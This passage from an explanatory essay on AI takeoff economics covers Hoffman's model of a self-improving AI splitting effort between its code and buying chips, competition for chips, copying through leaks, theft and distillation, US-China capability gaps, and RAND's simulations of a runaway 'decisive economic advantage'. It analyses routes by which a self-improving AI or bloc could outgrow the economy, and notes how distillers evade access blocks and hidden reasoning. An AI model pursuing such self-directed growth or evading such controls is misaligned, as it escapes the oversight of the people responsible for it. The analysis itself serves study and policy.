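The exponents measure how much each ingredient matters. If α is 1/2, for instance, quadrupling S doubles intelligence. (This β is not the one used earlier for ideas getting harder to find.) The AI puts a share x of its effort into its own software and uses the rest to earn money for hardware:

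dS/dt = b · x · I

dH/dt = c · (1 − x) · I

Here b is the amount of software that one unit of effort produces, and c is the amount of hardware that the earnings from one unit of effort will buy. When chips get more expensive, c falls.

The best split is easiest to find by adding up all the effort the AI has made so far. Call this total E, and ignore the small stocks of software and hardware that the AI started with. Then S = b·x·E and H = c·(1 − x)·E, and so

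I = b^α · c^β · x^α · (1 − x)^β · E^(α+β)

The split affects only x^α · (1 − x)^β, which is largest when α/x = β/(1 − x). That gives

x = α / (α + β)

Effort accumulates at the rate I, so the total E follows the growth equation with r = α + β. Growth is exponential if α + β equals 1 and faster than exponential if it is greater than 1. If α and β are both 0.6, better software and more hardware would together be enough for an explosion, though neither would be enough alone.

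If α and β are both 1/2 and b and c are both 1 per year, the AI grows fastest by splitting its effort equally between code and earning. Its intelligence then doubles about every 17 months. If it puts 90% of its effort into code instead, doubling takes about 28 months.

Neither b nor c appears in the formula for x, so the price of chips doesn't affect the split. An hour of earning buys less hardware when chips are expensive, but the AI then has fewer chips, so each extra one is worth more to it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. Price does affect the growth rate, which halves in the example when the price quadruples. Hoffman finds that the split also stays the same if chips get steadily cheaper or the AI's wages rise. But he treats prices as constant over each short step, so this is only approximately true unless the AI improves much faster than prices change.

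Hoffman's simplest version uses a different formula, I = ln(SH). The best split is again half and half, but intelligence grows far more slowly, because each tenfold increase in hardware adds only a fixed amount. The conditions for exponential or faster growth apply to the version with exponents.

If the AI stops trading and spends all its effort on its own code, nothing changes at first, because at the best split of effort an extra hour of coding is worth as much as an extra hour of earning. But its hardware no longer grows, and with α at 1/2 its progress slows from exponential to linear. After ten years it is 6 times as intelligent as at the start, while an AI that kept trading is 148 times as intelligent.

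This supports Hanson only if α is below 1. With α equal to 1, an AI that never buys another chip still grows exponentially, and with α above 1, its growth accelerates until the curve is vertical. It would still grow faster by trading, but it could outgrow the economy without doing so. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore depends on the size of α.

### When several AIs want the same chips

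In the model so far, the AI can buy as many chips as it likes without raising their price. That assumption is reasonable for a small project but not for a large one, especially if its rivals are also buying chips.

Suppose chipmakers produce a fixed number of chips each year, and a group of equally capable AIs bid for them. When every AI doubles its intelligence, each has twice as much to spend, so the price of chips doubles and each gets the same number as before. The table compares this with the two earlier cases. All three begin with intelligence, software and hardware at 1, and the bidders initially pay the same chip price as the AI that buys freely.

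| Situation (α = β = 1/2) | Intelligence after 5 years | Intelligence after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys chips at a fixed price, half its effort on code | 12 | 148 |
| Bids against equal rivals for a fixed yearly output, half its effort on code | 5.3 | 14 |
| Buys nothing, all its effort on code | 3.5 | 6 |

Much of the bidders' spending is wasted from their point of view, since it only pushes up the price of chips. If they all cut the share of effort they put into buying chips from a half to a tenth, they would get the same chips, write more code, and reach 23 after ten years instead of 14. But a bidder that cut back alone would lose chips to the others.

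Higher prices should also lead chipmakers to build more factories. *Superintelligence 6* mentions that a surge in demand from AI could make the world's installed computing power grow quickly. If the stock of chips grows exponentially and α is below 1, intelligence in the model grows in the long run at β/(1 − α) times the rate at which the stock of chips grows. When the exponents add up to 1, the two rates are equal, and the AIs can't outgrow the chip industry. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.5, intelligence grows two and a half times as fast as the stock of chips, but its growth rate still depends on how fast that stock grows.

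The tie breaks once α exceeds 1, where α is the number of times intelligence doubles when total research effort doubles and hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates above 1 for a similar quantity, the "returns to research effort". If those estimates applied to α, a shortage of chips would slow a takeoff without preventing it. But hardware was improving throughout the period the estimates describe, and researchers used it for experiments, so some of the progress attributed to effort may have come from chips, and the true α could be below 1.

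Competition for scarce chips can also help a leader against a follower, even while it slows both down. When each AI could buy all the chips it wanted at a fixed price, the follower could repeat everything the leader did, six months later. With scarce chips, the leader's purchases have already driven up the price by the time the follower buys. Suppose the leader has twice as much software and twice as much hardware. If the exponents α and β add up to 1, the leader is twice as intelligent, earns twice as much, and buys two-thirds of each year's chips. The ratio between them stays at 2, but with a fixed yearly output of chips, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the follower's delay keeps growing. If the exponents add up to 1.2, the leader is 2.3 times as intelligent, buys about 70% of the chips, and pulls further ahead each year.

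### The industry of 2025 and 2026

The hardware side of the AI industry looks much as Hanson would expect. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training and sells them to competing companies. Google designs its own chips, but it relies on the same Taiwanese manufacturer as Nvidia, TSMC, and rents its chips to Anthropic, a direct rival. Google also owns part of Anthropic. Hanson included such shareholdings in his list because a company that owns part of a rival minds less if the rival wins and has more reason to share what it knows.

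Training methods are more secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest. But they have turned out to transfer between AI systems more easily than Yudkowsky expected, because the leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer. A training trick that works for one company will often work for another. Trained models are harder to combine, since a company can't take a useful part out of a rival's model and fit it into its own.

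This is close to the mixed case that Hoffman modelled, with shared hardware and private software. *Paths to singleton* gives a few reasons why companies with secret software might still stay roughly level. One is leaks (the next section covers copying without payment). Another is that a company may profit most from a secret AI by renting it out, which would let a rival with enough money use the best AI available for its own research. Developers already sell access to powerful models, but this keeps rivals level only if the models on sale are as good at AI research as the ones developers use themselves.

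Extra intelligence may also not be worth its cost until the economy has grown. In Hoffman's example, a specialist who can save half a cent per sale is too expensive for a single restaurant but worth hiring for a chain of thousands. Similarly, a company that has fallen behind may profit from catching up when the leader wouldn't yet profit from going further. This would hold leaders back only if they could find better uses for their money, and the amount invested in AI suggests that investors don't expect to find any. Hoffman warns that the restraint disappears if intelligence remains the best investment available, and that a leading project with increasing returns could then get too far ahead to catch.

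Investors also affect how the AI should divide its effort. In Hoffman's model, their money can buy chips but not the AI's private software. If α and β are equal and outside money makes up more than half of the total budget, the AI should put all its own effort into code and leave the chips to the investors. The company's growth would still depend on the price of chips and on whether investors kept paying for them, even though it might look independent of the outside economy because its AI worked only on the next AI.

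A country would depend less on outsiders than a company does, because it can contain the chip designers, power stations and investors as well as the AI developer. Forethought asks whether the leading country in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. But even the United States is far from self-sufficient, because its AI companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands.

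## How quickly rivals catch up by copying

A chip factory takes years and billions of dollars to duplicate, but a method for training a better AI model may take only a sentence to describe. Once the leader has found the method, rivals can often use it without paying for the research. Economists call this a spillover. In AI, spillovers come from published research, staff who change jobs, models that anyone can download, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

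### How progress leaks out

A follower doesn't always need the details of what the leader did to catch up. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a "four minute mile" effect, where other labs put serious effort into a goal once one lab has shown it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1.

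Staff take less visible knowledge with them when they change jobs. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) describes "algorithmic secrets", such as training recipes, research ideas and practical tips, which researchers often carry from one company or country to another. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Job moves can also help the leader. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and frontier labs often hire from their rivals.

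Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model or build on it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on them. Companies can change their minds about openness. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model's weights private, at least at first.

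A follower that stole the weights of a closed model would get the whole model at once. Toner estimates that a leading model's file is several terabytes, so copying it out unnoticed would be hard but possible. The theft would save the follower months of work and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The thefts Toner lists involved less valuable material. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages. A former Google engineer took confidential files, largely about the company's AI chips. In 2026 hackers seized four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs.

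Unless it steals the weights, a lab that copies a rival still has a lot to do. Even if it instantly understood the rival's new method, it would need to train a model with it, which takes about three months in Epoch AI's example. MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If they could simply copy what works, they wouldn't need so many experiments.

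### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation began as a way to make large models cheaper to run. Google still uses it to make its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. To distil a rival's model, a developer buys access to it, sends it many questions, keeps the most useful answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

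This matters most to companies with few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. A fourfold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half. The evidence is thin, though. One data point is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training.

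Smaller models also learn less from the same teacher model. R1 scored 80% on the AIME mathematics competition, while the models that DeepSeek distilled from it scored between 29% and 73%, with the smallest doing worst. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. They can copy examples of good reasoning, but to reason well across many kinds of task they probably still need a lot of training by trial and error, which the follower has to do at its own expense.

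Developers have nevertheless put a lot of effort into distillation. According to Toner, Anthropic identified more than 16 million exchanges from over 24,000 accounts as attempts by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to distil its Claude models. In September 2026 three American security agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Z.ai of taking billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million left out the cost of the distilled data. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

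People disagree about how much distillation has helped rivals catch up. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor.

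The number of exchanges shows that Chinese companies find distillation useful, but not how far behind they would be without it. If distillation provides a several-fold saving, as Epoch AI estimates, it would be very important to a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power, but other methods would still have to close a large part of the gap. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued that the copied abilities might not last as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

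### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Distillation helps a follower approach the performance of an existing model. The economist Parker Whitfill has suggested that a follower could also use the leader's model to build that model's successor. Whitfill was responding to people who expect self-improvement to keep the current leader ahead. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has argued that self-improvement could secure America's lead over China.

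Suppose a company's sixth model builds its seventh, and the seventh builds its eighth. If the company then sells access to the eighth, a rival can use it to build a ninth. The rival never had to develop the seventh or eighth, and if it spends the savings on computing power, it may finish the ninth first. But the rival saves less than the full cost of developing those two models, because some of what the leader spent went on staff and data centres that it still has.

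The follower's position also depends on how long the leader uses a new model privately before selling it. If both companies take equally long to build a successor once they have the model, the leader stays ahead by the length of this delay. With a two-month delay and four-month generations, the follower is half a generation behind, no matter how many models the leader has built. If generations shorten to one month and the delay stays the same, the follower is two generations behind. Copying therefore becomes less effective as self-improvement speeds up, unless leaders release their models sooner.

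A leader could also keep its best models for its own researchers and sell only weaker models, specialised tools, or products made by its AI. The follower would then have only the weaker models to build on. This is the most effective defence, but the leader gives up revenue while competitors are still selling.

Limiting how much access each customer can buy would cost the leader less. Automated research may require thousands of copies of a model working at once, so a leader could sell enough access for ordinary business use while running far more copies itself. It can also forbid customers from using its model to build competing ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with some exceptions. These rules are hard to enforce. The agencies' advisory describes fake accounts, resellers that strip out identifying information, and automatic switching to a new route when a developer blocks the old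 one. A request to speed up training code looks much the same whether it comes from a rival or an ordinary customer.

Similarly, OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning so that rivals can't train on it. Distillers have tried to get around this by asking a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would unknowingly get worse answers. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but does little to stop Whitfill's fast follower, because a company that uses the model to write training code needs only the code.

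Even if leaders keep their newest models private, older abilities quickly get cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, in about eleven months a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford as much AI work of today's quality as the leader can afford now. The leader would have better models by then, and would benefit from the same fall in costs.

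### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the gap measure the time between a leading model first reaching a score and a follower's model matching it. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The top American companies are close together on this index. In scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's best model had 159 points, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the other three were roughly two to four months behind OpenAI. But the margin of error for OpenAI's model runs from 156 to 167 and overlaps with the others' margins, so their order is uncertain.

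Between January and May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. Four months may be too low, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

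The lag between American and Chinese models is longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has measured the gap with a method from educational testing. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

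chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then converts the abilities to a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds on any given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

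On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that nobody outside CAISI could train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests could overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rely on outside companies to host the open models, which may make those models perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model itself.

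The gap was somewhat smaller a few months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The table also includes two newer results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

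| Comparison | Measure | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI, overall index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI, overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open and closed models | Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
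| Chinese and American models | Epoch AI, overall index | since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI, five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models | CAISI, overall | July 2026 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, posed the biggest challenge to these figures. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead and beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps. Only the two newest American models did better in a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported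 that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had concluded that the old rule of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test of 41 tasks, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible, because a follower can copy only the answers it can get, and the public versions of American models have system-level safeguards that should block many requests for help with hacking. The agencies tested the American models with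 those safeguards switched off.

The remaining gap may matter little to customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A follower can therefore take some of the leader's revenue before catching up, leaving the leader with less money for research.

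### Leads that outsiders can't see

Most of these comparisons start from the day a model comes out, but the developer may have been using it for months by then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, and released it in March 2023. A rival that matched GPT-4 on its release day would have appeared to have caught up with OpenAI when it was still seven months behind.

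To correct for this, we can add the leader's release delay to the public gap and subtract the follower's. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a spring 2026 LessWrong comment, makes roughly this calculation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a public gap of under two months. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February, while Moonshot probably released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The commenter put the real gap at about six months. This is only an informed guess, since outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model.

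An unreleased model may also be much better at some things and hardly better at others. In CAISI's July report, a preview version of Mythos scored 57% on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 80%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Leaving Mythos out would have hidden much of the lead in hacking but almost none of the lead in this kind of programming.

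The part of a lead that comes from unreleased models is especially important for self-improvement, because a developer can use those models for its own research. If companies start keeping their best models private for longer, the gap between released models could shrink even as the leader's actual lead grows.

### Copying when AI does the research

Since 2023, Chinese developers have stayed between four and fourteen months behind the American frontier, even though the leading American companies have far more computing power. This is good evidence that copying and the followers' own research can together keep a rival close, at least among publicly released models. But catching up isn't always quick. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of one set of machine-learning tasks, found that open models still hadn't matched o1 eleven months after its preview, even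 though R1, an open model, came out only four months after it.

People did most of the research during this period, but they may not in the next one. Suppose automated research triples the pace of progress and Chinese developers stay seven months behind. The gap would grow from about 8 points on Epoch AI's index to about 24, which is the difference between a GPT-4o version from November 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro a year later. To keep the gap at 8 points, they would have to catch up in a little over two months, less time than the three-month training run in Epoch AI's example. Faster AI progress could shorten training runs, and it could shrink time leads in the way Kokotajlo described, but the capability gap could still grow.

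Leaders may also benefit more from automated research, because they have more chips to run their best models on. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same. It also thinks the gap in computing power may grow over the next two or three years, because America is investing hugely in data centres and restricting chip sales to China. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

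Automated researchers would help followers too, by reconstructing an unpublished method from a few hints or testing many guesses about how a rival trained its model. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that self-improvement will speed up progress dramatically. He expects thousands of similar AI agents to duplicate one another's work, and human decisions about what to try and who gets the chips to remain a bottleneck. If progress stays closer to linear, as he predicts, followers will have about as much time to copy as they do now. But he also sees two or three labs gathering both the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

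Much of today's copying is possible because leaders need money and so sell access to their best models, or to models not far behind. If a model became more valuable for doing research than as a product, its owner would have good reason to stop selling it. Followers could then no longer distill from it or use it to help build their next model.

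## When a lead grows and when it fades

A leader that stops selling its best AI makes copying harder, but gives up revenue it could have spent on chips and learns less from how customers use the system. To find out whether its lead grows overall, we need a model that includes copying, use and investment together. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, contains such a model for two rival blocs, each a country or group of countries.

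In Sytsma's terms, a bloc has a "decisive economic advantage" when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. A large lead doesn't count if it is shrinking. A bloc could have this advantage without being able to force anyone to do anything, so a decisive economic advantage is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

### Three gaps that feed one another

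The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap, T, compares how capable their AI is. The deployment gap, D, compares how much work AI does in each economy, and the hardware gap, H, compares the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.4 means it has four times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

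dT/dt = φ + λ_T·T + β·min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρ·T + λ_D·D − τ·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μ·Y + λ_H·H

The Greek letters φ, ξ and ψ have new meanings here. They stand for temporary head starts from outside the model, such as better research staff or looser regulation.

In the first equation, λ_T is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. Copying lowers λ_T, and self-improvement raises it because better AI helps build even better AI. If copying is stronger, λ_T is negative and the gap tends to close. A value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years if nothing else affects it. The last term is what the leader learns from using AI more widely than the follower. It contains the smaller of D and H because a bloc learns only from AI it has the hardware to run.

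In the second equation, better AI gets more use (ρ), while the follower's own adoption tends to close the gap (λ_D). The τ term slows deployment when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. In the third equation, a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ), while the follower catches up by building its own (λ_H).

Y is the income gap, given by

Y = α·K + (1 − α)·(T + D)

where K is the gap in ordinary capital, such as factories, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment responds at once, K equals T + D, and so does Y. If it responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

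### Copying against feedback

Suppose the head starts are over and hardware is plentiful. The first two equations then become

dT/dt = λ_T·T + β·D

dD/dt = ρ·T + λ_D·D

In the long run both gaps grow or shrink at the same rate, g. We can therefore replace dT/dt with g·T and dD/dt with g·D. Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling T·D gives

(g − λ_T)(g − λ_D) = βρ

This has two solutions for g, which add up to λ_T + λ_D and multiply to λ_T·λ_D − βρ. The gaps close only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product:

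λ_T + λ_D < 0 and λ_T·λ_D > βρ

Sytsma assumes that the deployment gap always tends to close, so λ_D is negative. The second condition can then hold only if λ_T is also negative, which means the first holds automatically. So for a lead to fade, the product of the rates at which the two gaps close must exceed the product of the strengths of the two links between them. A lead can grow even if each gap would close on its own, provided better AI leads to enough extra use and extra use leads to enough improvement.

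A lead fades in the report's "scaling wall" parameter set, where every advantage fades quickly and the links are weak. It grows in the "development flywheel" set, where advantages fade almost as quickly but the links are very strong.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ_T and λ_D | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.2 and −0.2 |
| β and ρ | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| λ_T·λ_D | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
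| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Gaps with plentiful hardware | halve every 3.9 years | double every year |
| Gaps with scarce hardware | halve every 3.1 years | double every 4.5 years |

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's ratio to the follower, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. If a gap doubles every year, a leader that starts 1.3 times as far along as its rival is 1.7 times as far along after one year, 8 times after three and more than 4,000 times after five.

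Scarce hardware slows the flywheel a lot but doesn't stop it. The leader can learn only from the AI it can run, so its advantage must first raise income and pay for new hardware before it improves the technology. The gaps close only if λ_T·(λ_H + μ) is greater than βμ. In the flywheel set, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so they don't close. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat because the shortage that slows the leader also keeps the poorer bloc from catching up.

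The report's Appendix A confirms the condition for plentiful hardware and shows that slow investment doesn't change it. Slow investment adds a third growth rate, −δ(1 − α), where δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. This rate is always negative, so slow investment can delay a runaway lead but not prevent it.

### Putting a number on an intelligence explosion

To decide how large λ_T could be, Sytsma starts from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimates for an explosion driven by software alone. Recent software progress has been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months, or a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Eth and Davidson thought that automating AI research might make this three to six times as fast, and Sytsma takes four times, which is three times more than before. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter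 of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

λ_T ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5 and uses it as the top of his range. Earlier studies of AI progress give the half some support, but the quarter is a guess, and changing it to a half would double the result. The estimates of an explosion are also weakly supported. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, experts disagree largely because past studies relied on flawed data and models.

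This calculation has a bigger problem. If only the leader has automated researchers, its extra speed adds a roughly fixed amount to the gap each year, as φ does in the model, whereas λ_T makes the gap grow in proportion to its size. If a leader starts out 1.65 times as advanced as its rival, a gap of 0.5, and the gap grows by 0.5 a year, the leader is 20 times as advanced after five years. With a λ_T of 0.5 instead, it is about 440 times as advanced. The extra speed should also disappear once the follower automates its own research, but λ_T applies throughout the simulation.

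The growth equation dA/dt = kA^r is a better way to estimate λ_T. If both blocs follow it and neither copies the other, a small gap grows at (r − 1) times their current rate of growth. With growth of 1.4 a year, r would have to be about 1.36 to produce a λ_T of 0.5, and higher still if the follower was copying. If r is 1 or less, λ_T can't be positive, however much of the research AI does. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" on which any gap can only grow. In RAND's model, this doctrine therefore holds only if the feedback is stronger than exponential (r above 1) and copying doesn't cancel it, or if the links through use and hardware are strong enough.

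### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the parameters at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ_T | Effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_D | Effect of the deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_H | Effect of the hardware gap on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
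| β | Learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Extra use of better AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Income put into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Yearly head starts | 0 to 1 |

Some of the ranges have a basis in history. The range for λ_D comes partly from the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and the range for λ_H from the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud computing to a wartime mobilisation of 10% of GDP. But β and ρ, which determine whether a flywheel is possible, have no precedent, so Sytsma let them vary from 0 to 1.

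The head starts lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The longest puts the leader about seven times ahead. Sytsma also compared economies where investment responds quickly with economies where it responds slowly, and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio in 20 years from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

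| Head start | Lead fades: fast investment | Lead fades: slow investment | 100-fold gap: fast investment | 100-fold gap: slow investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changes whether the lead fades, which fits the stability condition, since that condition doesn't include the head start. But a longer head start does make an extreme gap more likely within 20 years. In the remaining runs, about 28% of the total, the lead was growing but hadn't reached 100-fold. The leaders in those runs were on average only 30% richer than the followers after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

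Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_T. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat, and only two through the flywheel alone, which usually ran into a hardware shortage as deployment grew. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. It is sufficient only when self-improvement outweighs copying, because λ_T is the net effect of the two.

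Lasting dominance without an explosion is possible in the model but uncommon. About 2,500 runs should have drawn a positive λ_T, and more than three-quarters of those reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only about one in eighteen of the others. It is also slower: Sytsma's own summary of the report gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with a positive λ_T and 14.5 years without. The fastest runs took about three years.

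The share of runs that diverge is weak evidence of how likely divergence is in the real world. Sytsma drew λ_T from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and within his other ranges every positive value makes the lead grow. So 62.5% of runs diverge because of where he set the ends of that one range. Slightly more than half of the remaining runs converged, so if he had drawn only negative values of λ_T, the headline result would have been close to an even split.

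The range may also understate the speed of copying. At RAND's fastest rate, copying halves the technology gap in 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how quickly a follower catches up when the leader halts AI development. One of its calibrations closes 10.6% of the gap per month, which halves it in six and a half months. With plentiful hardware, λ_D at −0.2, and β and ρ drawn as Sytsma draws them, this faster rate would raise the share of runs that converge from about 23% to 60%. The rate is also calibrated, so it doesn't settle how fast copying will be, but the increase shows that convergence depends heavily on copying speed.

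### Whether the follower can stop it

To test what the follower could do, Sytsma then took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and restarted them from the moment when the leader was five times as rich, letting the follower act from then on. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

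| Follower's policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, λ_T positive | 100-fold gap avoided, λ_T negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

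Denial can break the hardware moat because it weakens several parts of the loop. When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it still delayed the gap by about seven years on average, compared with 1.3 years when λ_T was positive.

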